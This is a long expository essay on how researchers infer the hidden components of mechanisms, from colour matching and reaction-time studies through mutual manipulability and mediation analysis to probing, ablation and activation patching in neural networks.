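Two lights look the same if they produce the same *n* responses. To make a match, then, the observer has to satisfy *n* equations, and her only unknowns are the strengths of the primaries. In general she needs as many unknowns as there are equations. Since people need three primaries and never more, *n* is three. Thomas Young had already guessed this number at the start of the century, reasoning that no point on the retina could hold a separate receptor for every colour. In 1964, measurements of single cones, the receptors for daylight vision, confirmed it. (The eye also has rods, which work in dim light. Experimenters can largely avoid them by using bright lights at the centre of a person's gaze.)

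Colour matching shows only how many channels there are at the narrowest point between the light and the person's judgement, which may not be at the receptors. Three primaries would still be enough if four types of receptor fed into three channels further along. Another experiment that varies the environment helps to exclude this. Staring at a strongly coloured light makes the receptors less sensitive, some types more than others, and colours then look different. Yet over a wide range of conditions, lights that matched before still match. If four receptor types fed three channels, changing the balance among the four would generally upset the matches. The narrowest point is therefore probably at the receptors.

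However, matching cannot determine the three sensitivity curves. Replacing *S*₁ with *S*₁ + *S*₂ and keeping the other two curves, for example, leaves every predicted match unchanged, because two lights give equal responses under the new curves exactly when they did under the old ones. The same is true of any invertible linear transformation of the three curves. Researchers narrowed the possibilities by testing colour-blind people, assuming that some of them lacked one receptor type. They later checked the curves by measuring cones directly.

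### Timing hidden operations

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to measure how long mental operations take by comparing reaction times in three tasks. A simple reaction task has one signal and one response. A go/no-go task has several possible signals, and the person responds to only one of them. A choice task has a different response for each signal. Donders supposed that the go/no-go task adds telling the signals apart to the simple reaction, and that the choice task also adds selecting a response. If the average times were 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, telling the signals apart would take 240 − 200 = 40 milliseconds and selecting a response would take 290 − 240 = 50 milliseconds.

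This subtraction is valid only if adding an operation leaves all the others unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. The assumption can easily fail. Someone waiting for a single known signal can prepare her movement in advance, but with several possible signals she has to hold back. Some of the extra 40 milliseconds would then be due to lost preparation. The go/no-go task may also involve a choice between moving and keeping still.

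Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, which he published in 1969, doesn't require anyone to add or remove a whole operation. The experimenter keeps the task the same and makes different aspects of it harder. In Sternberg's own task, a person memorizes a few digits, sees another digit, and indicates whether it was one of them. The experimenter can vary how clear the digit is and how many digits the person has memorized. Suppose the average times in milliseconds come out like this:

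| | Two digits memorized | Four digits memorized |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear digit** | 480 | 560 |
| **Blurred digit** | 550 | 630 |

Blurring adds 70 milliseconds whatever the length of the list, and the longer list adds 80 whether or not the digit is blurred. We would expect this if blurring slows an operation that identifies the digit and a longer list slows a separate operation that compares it with memory. If the last figure were 700, blurring would add 70 milliseconds with two digits and 140 with four, which would suggest that both factors affect the same operation. For example, the person might be comparing a blurred image with each memorized digit in turn, taking an extra 35 milliseconds each time. Sternberg found that the effects were close to additive in practised people.

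His method assumes that each operation starts only when the one before it has finished, and that slowing an operation changes how long it takes but not what it passes on. Under these assumptions, factors that affect different operations must have additive effects on the average time. But James McClelland showed in 1979 that operations that overlap in time, each passing on partial results as it goes, can also produce nearly additive effects. Much like a double dissociation, additive times are therefore evidence for separate operations, but researchers still have to compare that explanation with others.

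### What input–output experiments cannot settle

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much anyone could learn about a machine just by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The output depends on the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the input.

Moore proved that no finite set of experiments can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beforehand. Some other machine would give the same results in those experiments but behave differently in a further one. For example, a machine might work like a combination lock and do nothing unusual until it receives one particular sequence of a thousand inputs. Someone who has tried only shorter sequences cannot rule this out. People who can only type to a language model face the same difficulty.

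The experimenter can do better if she knows an upper limit on the number of states and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other, so that no input permanently puts some states out of reach. She can then work out from a long enough experiment how the machine responds to every possible sequence of inputs. Even so, she may not know what is inside. For example, a button might turn a lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. A device with two internal states can do this, and so can one that cycles through four states and lights the lamp in every second state. She could distinguish the two devices by opening them, but not by any sequence of presses. Behaviour determines only the smallest machine that would act in the same way, and it does not show whether that machine's parts are relays or transistors.

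Moore assumed that the machine is free of noise and follows fixed rules, so his experimenter is better placed than a psychologist studying people, whose behaviour is noisy and who learn from the experiment. But the psychologist can often rule out strange machines on other grounds.

James Townsend found a more specific problem with Sternberg's task in the early 1970s. Sternberg had observed that each additional memorized digit adds about 38 milliseconds to the response, and inferred that people check the digits one at a time. Townsend showed that people could produce exactly the same times by checking all the digits at once. Suppose there are two digits, and a check at full speed takes 40 milliseconds on average. Suppose an unfinished check is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. If the checks run one after the other, the first finishes after 40 milliseconds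 on average and the second after 80.

If both checks start together and share a fixed capacity, each runs at half speed and would take 80 milliseconds on average. With two running, though, the first finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds. The other then has the full capacity and takes another 40 on average. The two processes produce the same entire distribution of times, so running more trials of the same experiment would not distinguish them. The argument assumes that capacity can move instantly from a finished check to an unfinished one, and that the experimenter observes only the times.

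Townsend and his colleagues later developed more informative experiments, which slow each check separately. In a simplified example, a person has to check two displayed items, and a check always takes 40 milliseconds for a clear item and 60 for a faint one. If the checks run one after the other, the total is 80 milliseconds with no faint items, 100 with one and 120 with two. If they run side by side, each at its own pace, the totals are 40, 60 and 60, because the response has to wait for the slower check. This comparison can rule out independent checks running side by side, but not side-by-side checks that share a fixed capacity, because their total time is still the sum of the work, which again gives 80, 100 and 120.

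John Anderson (1978) made a similar argument about the form in which people store information. Psychologists were debating whether people imagine objects using something like pictures or sentences. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found that when people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take steadily longer as the angle between the drawings increases, as if they were rotating a mental picture. But a process that updated a list of coordinates in small steps would also take longer for larger angles.

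Anderson's argument can be put generally. Suppose a theory describes a mental process *P* that acts on one kind of representation, and that *f* translates each such representation into a different kind without losing any distinctions. A rival theory can use the translated representations together with the process

*P*′ = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹

which translates a representation back, applies *P*, and translates the result again. The rival gives the same answer to every input. Behaviour can therefore test a representation and a process together, but it cannot test the representation alone.

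Anderson's result requires a translation that loses nothing, and it allows the rival theory to use any process, however contrived. Matching the reaction times requires a further assumption, because the extra translation might be slow. Zenon Pylyshyn and other critics emphasized these points. Anderson accepted that simplicity or physiological evidence might favour one theory, so his result is a limit on what behavioural evidence can settle by itself.

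### Whether a model built from behaviour explains

Psychologists continue to build models from behaviour, and philosophers disagree about what such a model achieves. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that it is a sketch of a mechanism, an incomplete description that researchers fill in by finding the parts that perform the operations. *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post on the same thesis, concludes that psychological explanation is not autonomous from neuroscience. A sketch still has value on this view, and Povich counts sketches as partial explanations. For example, long before anyone measured a cone, the theory of three receptors explained why a mixture of red and green can match yellow, and the measurements later filled in the details.

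A researcher has to add to an incomplete sketch to finish it, but she can turn an untested guess into a well-supported account just by gathering evidence. Craver worries that models built from behaviour may only redescribe the phenomenon, or show how something could possibly produce it, if their components don't correspond to real parts. He and David Kaplan raised this worry about the finger-wagging equation, which they think describes the switch without explaining it.

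In the same year, Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argued that some psychological models explain even though they are not sketches. One of his examples is JIM, John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognize objects by sight. JIM takes in a line drawing, finds features such as corners and axes of symmetry, and uses them to identify simple solids such as blocks and cones. It then recognizes the object from the arrangement of the solids. Like people, JIM does worse with pictures rotated in their own plane but does well with enlarged or mirrored ones.

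Some of JIM's components match nothing in the brain. Hummel and Biederman made distant units fire together by connecting them with links that carry signals infinitely fast, an assumption they call "clearly incorrect". Weiskopf thinks we shouldn't expect later research to replace these links with real ones, as we would if JIM were a sketch, because the links merely stand in for the fact that separate groups of neurons do fire together somehow. The brain also need not have a separate area for each of JIM's stages, as long as it carries out the corresponding processes in the right causal order.

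Weiskopf argues that behaviour limits what psychologists can propose about hidden parts. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN are two models of how people sort things into categories. ALCOVE compares a new object with every remembered example, while SUSTAIN can also use averages of similar examples. Psychologists have tested these different claims about memory largely through behaviour. The models also predict what people will do in untested conditions, and Weiskopf thinks this distinguishes an explanation from a summary of the data.

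This dispute is partly about what counts as a part. Weiskopf thinks a mechanism's parts should have reasonably definite locations, since the spatial layout of something like a heart matters to how it works. He doubts that the word "mechanism" would mean much if a mechanism's parts could be spread across most of the cortex. Povich allows parts that have no neat location, provided researchers can detect them reliably. By his definition, some of Weiskopf's models may describe mechanisms after all, but this would give a psychologist using them no reason to work differently.

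A more practical difference is in what a model lets people predict. Weiskopf notes that one can damage ALCOVE artificially and watch its performance decline, and treats this as evidence that such models allow control over the system. But damaging the program predicts the effects of damaging a brain only if one knows which brain damage corresponds to it. A model whose components match no identifiable parts of the brain doesn't supply that information. JIM could therefore explain well how recognition depends on the picture and still be of little use for predicting the effects of a stroke. Anderson's result adds to the difficulty, since a rival model could fit the same behaviour and divide the work differently among its components.

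Neither side has a finished account of explanation. Stinson (2013) objects in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models* that the sketch view glosses over difficulties about what cognitive models are and how psychologists work with them. Franklin-Hall (2016) complains in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have not got far beyond the slogan that "some explanations show how things work". If she is right, it will often be unclear exactly what a sketch is missing.

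### Whether behaviour has to come first

Krakauer and colleagues, who criticized the microprocessor experiment for lacking real behaviour, argue that researchers should study behaviour carefully before they study neurons. They follow the vision scientist David Marr, who compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Feathers make sense only to someone who knows something about flight. Similarly, a researcher recording from thousands of neurons needs to know what problem the animal is solving before she can tell which activity matters.

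One of their examples is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. In 2007, Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues tested whether patients move slowly because they would be inaccurate at higher speeds. They asked patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients could move as fast as healthy people and just as accurately, but they needed more attempts to produce enough movements at the required speed. This suggests that the disease makes people unconsciously reluctant to put effort into moving fast, in which case a neuroscientist who assumed the problem was accuracy would look for the wrong operation.

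The order is less strict in practice, because work on the parts sometimes changes what researchers think the phenomenon is. After HM's surgery, the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days, although he never remembered having done it before. Psychologists had mostly treated memory as one ability until the removal of a part, followed by a well-chosen behavioural test, showed that they had been trying to explain at least two.

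## Combining the two kinds of experiment: when a part counts as a component

Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex combined an environmental intervention with recordings from its cells. The recordings led to a detailed hypothesis about how the cells work, but could not show what any one cell contributes to seeing.

### Varying the stimulus and recording the parts

Hubel and Wiesel started with spots of light because of a discovery by Stephen Kuffler, in whose laboratory they worked. A cell in the visual system responds to light in only a small area of the visual field, called its receptive field. In 1953 Kuffler showed that some cells early in the visual pathway fire most when the centre of this area is bright and its surround is dark, while others fire most when the reverse is true. After discovering with the glass slide that cells in the cortex respond to lines, Hubel and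 Wiesel found two kinds of cell. Simple cells respond only to a line at a particular angle and in a particular place. Complex cells respond to a line at the right angle anywhere in the receptive field, or to a line moving in a particular direction.

They also proposed how the cells could do this. A simple cell could receive signals from several of Kuffler's cells whose receptive fields lie in a row, so that it fires most when a bar of light covers the whole row. A complex cell could receive signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle in different places.

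This model goes well beyond the recordings, which showed only that certain cells fire when certain lines appear. Bechtel thinks comparing successive stages gives a strong clue to what a cell does. Since the cortical cells respond selectively to lines and Kuffler's cells don't, some cells probably compute where the lines are from the pattern of spots. But the recorded cell may not be one of them, and its firing might even reflect feedback from later areas.

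It is also unclear what a cell's firing represents. A cell that fires most for vertical lines could be a detector of vertical lines. But most visual cells respond to a range of stimuli at different rates, and David Van Essen and Jack Gallant proposed that they are filters, which contribute something even when they fire slowly. Finding the stimulus that excites a cell most can't decide between these views. Bechtel suggests that lesions could help. Destroying some of the cells should affect how the animal sees a narrow set of stimuli if they are detectors, but cause subtler problems with many stimuli if they are filters.

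### Confirming a result and adding to it

Bechtel distinguishes two reasons for using several techniques on the same question. One is to confirm the results of one technique with another. In 1991, for example, James Haxby and colleagues used PET, a scan that measures blood flow in the brain, and found that people process what an object is and where it is along separate pathways. Lesion studies had already found this division in monkeys, so the results supported each other.

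More often, in Bechtel's view, researchers combine techniques because each provides information that the others can't. A lesion can show that a task depends on a region, recording can show what excites the cells there, and a brain scan can show which other regions are active during the task. Together, these results leave fewer plausible accounts of what the region does, although none of them confirms the others.

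Research on memory shows why this is useful. Remembering a word requires storing it and later retrieving it. If a person fails a memory test after brain damage, it is hard to tell which step went wrong, because every memory test requires both. Endel Tulving and colleagues tried to separate the steps by scanning healthy people during each one. To study storage, they asked people either to check whether a word contained the letter "a" or to decide whether it referred to a living thing. People later recognized more of the words from the living-thing task, so they had evidently stored those words better. The researchers subtracted the blood flow during the letter task from the blood flow during the living-thing task, much as Donders had subtracted reaction times, and found a difference in the left prefrontal cortex. To study retrieval, they compared sentences that people had heard the day before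 with new ones, and the old sentences increased blood flow in the right prefrontal cortex. The researchers proposed that the left side is more involved in storing memories of events and the right side in retrieving them.

Bechtel describes problems with both halves of this proposal. Randy Buckner pointed out that the left prefrontal cortex had also been active when people heard the old sentences. The subtraction removed this activity because new sentences produced it too, but the activity could still have been part of retrieving the memory. Other researchers then had people memorize unfamiliar faces instead of words, and found activity in the right prefrontal cortex during storage. The activity on the left may therefore have had more to do with the meaning of words than with storing memories.

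Tulving's group had found a clear pattern that others could replicate, but changing the stimuli changed its apparent meaning. There was also little evidence that damage to these regions impairs storage or retrieval. Without such evidence, the scans showed that the regions were active during the tasks, but not that the tasks depended on them.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver proposed a rule for combining the two kinds of evidence in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He wanted to know which of the many parts inside a system are components of the mechanism for a given behaviour. Suppose that a system S has a behaviour ψ, and that one of its parts, X, performs an operation φ. According to Craver, the following is enough to show that X's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing:

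1. X is part of S.
2. In the conditions of interest, some ideal intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. In the conditions of interest, some ideal intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. One of its neurons senses the touch. If an experimenter silences this neuron, the worm fails to back away. If she makes the worm back away by tapping its head, the neuron fires. Since the neuron is also inside the worm, it is a component of the mechanism for backing away by Craver's rule.

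Craver called this mutual manipulability, because one can change the behaviour by changing the part, and vice versa. Requiring both excludes things that pass only one test. The thump of the heart changes whenever the pumping changes, but muffling the sound would not affect the pumping, so the sound is a by-product. A calculator stops adding if someone removes its battery, but the battery does much the same thing whatever sum the user enters. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, similarly treat the loss of a behaviour after a lesion as only preliminary evidence, because the damaged part may have been a background condition for the mechanism.

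If neither intervention has any effect, Craver counts the part as irrelevant. If only one of them does, his rule gives no verdict.

### The objection that the intervention is fat-handed

The main objection concerns the word "ideal", which refers to Woodward's requirement that an intervention on one thing affect a second thing only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to test its effect on a part.

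Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when something touches them. The touch makes certain cells release potassium, which lowers the pressure inside them until their tissue collapses. The folding is made up of changes like these, so anything that makes the leaves fold must also change some of the parts. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a small change in one cell may make no difference to the leaf.)

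Baumgartner and Gebharter consider three ways in which the touch could affect both the folding and the release of potassium:

- The touch causes the folding, which causes the release.
- The touch causes the release, which causes the folding.
- The touch causes each of them separately.

The first two treat a whole and its part as cause and effect, which most mechanists reject. Craver and Bechtel had themselves argued against this, citing the philosopher David Lewis, who said that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. In their view, people who say that a whole affects its parts are combining two claims: that something causes the whole to change, and that this change consists partly of changes in the parts.

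If the touch causes the folding and the release separately, it is a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it influences its effect along more than one path. An ideal intervention on the folding can't also affect the potassium by another route, so Craver's third condition could never hold. Baumgartner and Gebharter read his rule as a definition that every component must satisfy, and conclude that it would leave mechanisms with no components. Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition, but it would still be of little use if nothing could meet it.

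Baumgartner and Gebharter then repair the rule by allowing fat-handed interventions when the extra path runs through the parts that make up the whole. They also require that a cause can sometimes change before its effect does. A whole and its parts change together, so they no longer count as cause and effect.

This makes the rule consistent but weakens the evidence it provides. If every touch changes both the folding and the cells, the two might share a cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also require every intervention that changes the whole's behaviour to change at least one proposed component. If the cells were not part of the folding, someone should eventually find a way to fold the leaves without affecting the cells. An experimenter might touch, shake and warm the plant. The more ways she tries without separating the two, the better her evidence that the folding is made up of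 what the cells do, although a later attempt could still separate them.

### A component as something between input and output

Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) by redescribing the experiments so that nobody has to intervene on a whole. The worm's behaviour is a process that starts with a tap on the head and ends with backward movement. An experimenter who taps the head intervenes on the start of this process, and the tap is an ordinary cause of the neuron's firing a moment later. What Craver had called an intervention on the whole is therefore an environmental intervention, combined with a recording of the part. Harinen had already used the idea of a part lying between cause and effect in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018).

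Craver and colleagues replace the old rule with four conditions, which are jointly enough to show that a part is a component:

- When the input is present, inhibiting the part prevents or changes the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, the part is active.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments.

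The last condition is new, and it rules out the tempting mistake of treating different activity in the same part as if it were the same. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving that neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. She could say that she had "activated" the neuron in both cases, but she would not know whether the bursts can make the worm turn. The amount of activity matters too. Brushing the worm with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and stimulating the neuron too strongly can kill it. Both effects are real, but they don't combine into a process that leads from brushing to the neuron's death, because no amount of brushing stimulates the neuron strongly enough to kill it.

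Craver and colleagues treat these experiments only as evidence. In their view, something is a component because it lies causally between the input and the output, and they stress that a component can fail the tests. One example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the axle between the pedals turns. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Removing one of a person's kidneys, by contrast, may have no measurable effect unless the body is under strain, because either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. Researchers can still identify such components in other ways, for example from the timing of events or from how the parts are connected.

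The reply is right that experimenters can change a behaviour only through its causes, as when they tap heads or show pictures. But philosophers still disagree about what makes a part belong to a mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new account escapes the confusion in the old one. Their rival theory, No De-Coupling, develops the idea of fat-handedness. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe it as the view that the relation between a whole and its components best explains why nobody can change the whole's behaviour without changing that of its components. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, instead defends Craver's original approach.

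Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general when two activities are of the same kind, and that their account covers single events but not types of mechanism. A critic could also ask whether their account makes a component anything more than an intermediate cause. They would answer that the behaviour of the whole is the organized series of intermediate steps. On either account, an experimenter needs to vary the inputs as well as the parts. Craver and colleagues need this to show that the input drives the part, and Baumgartner and Gebharter need it to look for an input that changes the whole but not its parts.

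### A toy mechanism with three parts

A small invented mechanism shows how much can depend on the combination. Consider a burglar alarm with two inputs, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The input *x* is movement in the room, and *z* is a switch that the owner turns on when she is at home. The alarm has two motion sensors, A and B, and a cut-out, C, which comes on if something moves while the switch is on. The siren sounds if at least one sensor is on and the cut-out is off:

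A = *x*, B = *x*, C = *x* AND *z*

output = (A OR B) AND NOT C

Recording every part in every condition gives these values:

| *x* | *z* | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The siren sounds only when something moves and the switch is off. A machine with a single part that computes *x* AND NOT *z* would behave the same way, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the two. Moore proved this kind of limit for machines in general.

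Now suppose an experimenter can open the alarm and silence any of its parts by forcing them to 0. The next table gives the output for every combination of silenced parts and inputs. Outputs that differ from the intact alarm's are in bold.

| Parts silenced | *x* = 0, *z* = 0 | *x* = 0, *z* = 1 | *x* = 1, *z* = 0 | *x* = 1, *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
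| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

If the experimenter leaves the switch off and silences one part at a time, nothing changes. She might conclude that the alarm doesn't need any of its three parts. Silencing A and B together stops the siren, which reveals that each sensor can do the other's job. But C still seems to do nothing. Its role appears only when she turns the switch on and silences C, because the siren then sounds when it should stay quiet. (She could also force C on while the switch is off and find that this stops the siren. That would tell her what C can do, but not what makes it come on in ordinary use.)

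Recordings can help her choose which parts to silence and when. A and B always have the same value, which suggests silencing them together. C comes on only when both inputs are on, so she should silence it in that condition. But recordings can't replace the interventions. Suppose the alarm also has an indicator light, D, which comes on whenever something moves and has no connection to the siren. Recordings of D would be identical to recordings of A. Silencing A and B together stops the siren, but silencing A and D together does not, so she can tell a sensor from an indicator only by silencing parts.

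In the alarm, sensor A is on when movement sets off the siren, and forcing A on makes the siren sound in an empty room. But silencing A alone has no effect, so A fails the conditions from Craver and colleagues in the same way as a kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another approach, based on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation, that handles this case more easily. It counts a part as a component if it is a non-redundant member of some set of conditions that is enough for the behaviour, even if another set would also be enough. A being on and C being off are together enough to sound the siren, and C being off isn't enough by itself. A therefore counts as a component, and so does B.

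Whether C passes depends on which phenomenon the experimenter wants to explain. If the phenomenon is the siren sounding when something moves, C fails every test, because it is off when the siren sounds, silencing it changes nothing, and forcing it on stops the siren. If the phenomenon is the siren staying quiet while the owner walks around, C passes, because it comes on then, silencing it lets the siren sound, and forcing it on with the switch off keeps the siren quiet. An experimenter who had never touched the switch would not know there was a second phenomenon to explain.

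### The number of possible experiments

The table has 32 entries because each of the three parts can be intact or silenced, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and each combination meets 2² = 4 input conditions. For *n* parts and *k* conditions that can each be on or off, the number of experiments is

2ⁿ × 2ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ

With 50 parts and 20 conditions, this comes to 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, experiments. At a million per second, they would take roughly 37 million years. If the experimenter silenced at most two parts at a time, she would still need about 1.3 billion experiments to test every combination of conditions, and she would miss any operation that three different parts can each perform. These counts include only silencing, although parts can usually take many values between off and fully on.

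Researchers therefore cannot run every possible experiment on a large mechanism. They have to choose a few, using recordings, knowledge of how the parts are connected, and guesses about what the system needs to compute.

### Direct and indirect effects

The tests for components show whether a part is a component, but researchers often want to know how much of an effect passes through it. Craver and colleagues point to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome goes through something in between, called the mediator. For example, exercise may lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight, the mediator, and partly in other ways.

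The computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to develop general definitions. Let *M*(*x*) be the value that the mediator takes by itself when the cause has the value *x*. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the outcome when the cause has the value *x* and the mediator has the value *m*. If the cause changes from 0 to 1, then

total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

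indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

To get the direct effect, researchers change the cause but hold the mediator at the value it would have had without that change. To get the indirect effect, they leave the cause alone and set the mediator to the value it would have had if the cause had changed. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through this mediator; it may still pass through other parts. When chance affects the outcome, researchers use averages.

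In simple cases the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If *M* = *ax* and *Y* = *cx* + *bM*, for instance, the direct effect is *c*, the indirect effect is *ab*, and the total is *c* + *ab*. The effects need not add up when parts back each other up or block each other, as they do in the alarm:

| Change | Other input | Mediator | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
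| Movement starts | Switch off | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement starts | Switch off | A and B together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Movement starts | Switch on | C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch turns on | Movement | C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With sensor A as the mediator, the direct and indirect effects are both 1, even though the total effect is also only 1, because A and B can each carry the whole effect alone. Treating the two sensors as one mediator reduces the direct effect to 0, which shows that none of the effect bypasses the pair.

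When the switch is on, movement turns on both the sensors and C, the part that blocks them. The two influences cancel, so movement has no total effect on the siren. Its direct effect is 1, because the siren would sound if C did not respond, but someone watching only the siren might think that the alarm does not respond to movement.

The indirect effect can also differ from what silencing a part reveals. The total effect always equals the direct effect plus

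*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

which is how much the outcome depends on the mediator's change once the cause is present. For A with the switch off, this difference is 0, since the siren sounds with or without A. The indirect effect of 1 comes from turning A on when nothing is moving. A researcher could therefore report that all of the effect passes through A or that none of it does, depending on whether she added A's activity to a quiet alarm or removed it from a sounding one.

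These effects are hard to measure in people because *Y*(1, *M*(0)) describes a situation that doesn't normally occur. Nobody can observe a person who exercises but has exactly the weight she would have had without exercising. Researchers have to estimate her blood pressure from other people's data and assume, among other things, that no unmeasured factor affects both weight and blood pressure. In an artificial neural network, they can create this kind of situation by running the network on two inputs and copying a part's value from one run into the other, which is the idea behind activation patching.

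## Editing the internals of a neural network: methods and what they have found

Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, set any of them to a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run from there, and then restore the original exactly. Neuroscientists can't do the same with a brain, because an electrode picks up only a few of its billions of cells and a surgeon can't put a hippocampus back to see whether the patient's memory returns. A network with fixed weights also computes the same probabilities from the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so an unedited run is a fair comparison for an edited one. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that such techniques offer more control than neuroscientists can currently hope for.

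### What a probe can and cannot show

Some methods for studying activations only record them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If **h** is the list of activations at one place in the network, the probe learns a list of weights **w** and a number *b*, and it predicts "plural" whenever

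**w** · **h** + *b* > 0

If a linear probe for grammatical number does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. However, the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. Attention scores, which show how much an attention head draws on each position in the text, have a similar weakness, because researchers can switch off many heads without much effect on performance, whatever those heads attend to.

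Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Millière and Buckner say that a pattern of activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, influences the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the property. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the pattern.

Still, a probe can help researchers decide what to change. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without being given the board or the rules. Using probes, they could tell from its activations which squares were occupied and by which colour. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions changed accordingly. Li's group had needed a nonlinear probe, but Neel Nanda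 and colleagues later found that a linear one worked if it distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, rather than black from white. They could then change the model's predictions by adding a single direction to its activations. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong property, even when the activations contain the relevant information.

### Ablation

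The simplest edit is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The rest of the network still requires a number in place of the component's output, so the researcher has to choose one.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which can do more damage than intended. Suppose a component normally outputs 9, 10 or 11, depending on the input. Later components have adapted during training to receive about 10, so a 0 may disrupt them even if they never used the difference between 9 and 11. Mean ablation avoids this by substituting the average, 10, which removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. But the average may be a value that the component never produces, such as 0 for a component that outputs −5 for half of the inputs and 5 for the other half. Resampling ablation instead substitutes the component's value from another input, chosen at random. Researchers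 repeat this many times because any one replacement might happen to suit the original input.

Both alternatives also require her to choose the other inputs. If every sentence in her sample repeats a name, the average will still carry information about the repetition, so she will learn nothing about how the network detects it.

Researchers can also remove a piece of information without removing a component. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this by training a probe and then subtracting from the activations the direction that the probe used:

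**h**′ = **h** − ((**w** · **h**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

Removing an activation's component along **w** stops that probe from distinguishing singular from plural. Another probe might still do so using a different direction, so researchers trained a new probe and repeated the procedure until new probes could detect little of the distinction. If the network then does worse at a task, it was probably using the removed information. In a later experiment, they edited activations in BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to indicate wrongly that a verb was inside or outside a relative clause. The edits changed how often BERT chose the wrong singular or plural form, in the direction that linguistic theory predicts.

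### Activation patching

Ablation shows what happens when a component's information is missing. Activation patching shows what happens when the component carries information from a different input, which makes it easier to tell what that information is. Millière and Buckner describe it with an example:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. This is the clean run, and the model answers "Paris".
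2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". This is the corrupted run, and the model answers "Berlin".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the first run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model used it.

Researchers usually want to know how far the answer moved. They often measure it with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin", then

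patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The score is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this component restored three quarters of the effect. In mediation analysis, this score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is negative if patching moves the difference further from its clean value, and above 1 if patching moves the difference past that value.

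The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by putting an activation from the Germany run into the France run. The two directions answer different questions. Suppose that two components, P and Q, both carry the name of the country. In one network either of them is enough to produce "Paris", and in another network both are needed. With the same formula, patching P alone gives these scores:

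| | Restore P in a corrupted run | Corrupt P in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| **Either part is enough** | 1: the answer returns | 1: the answer survives |
| **Both parts are needed** | 0: the answer does not return | 0: the answer is lost |

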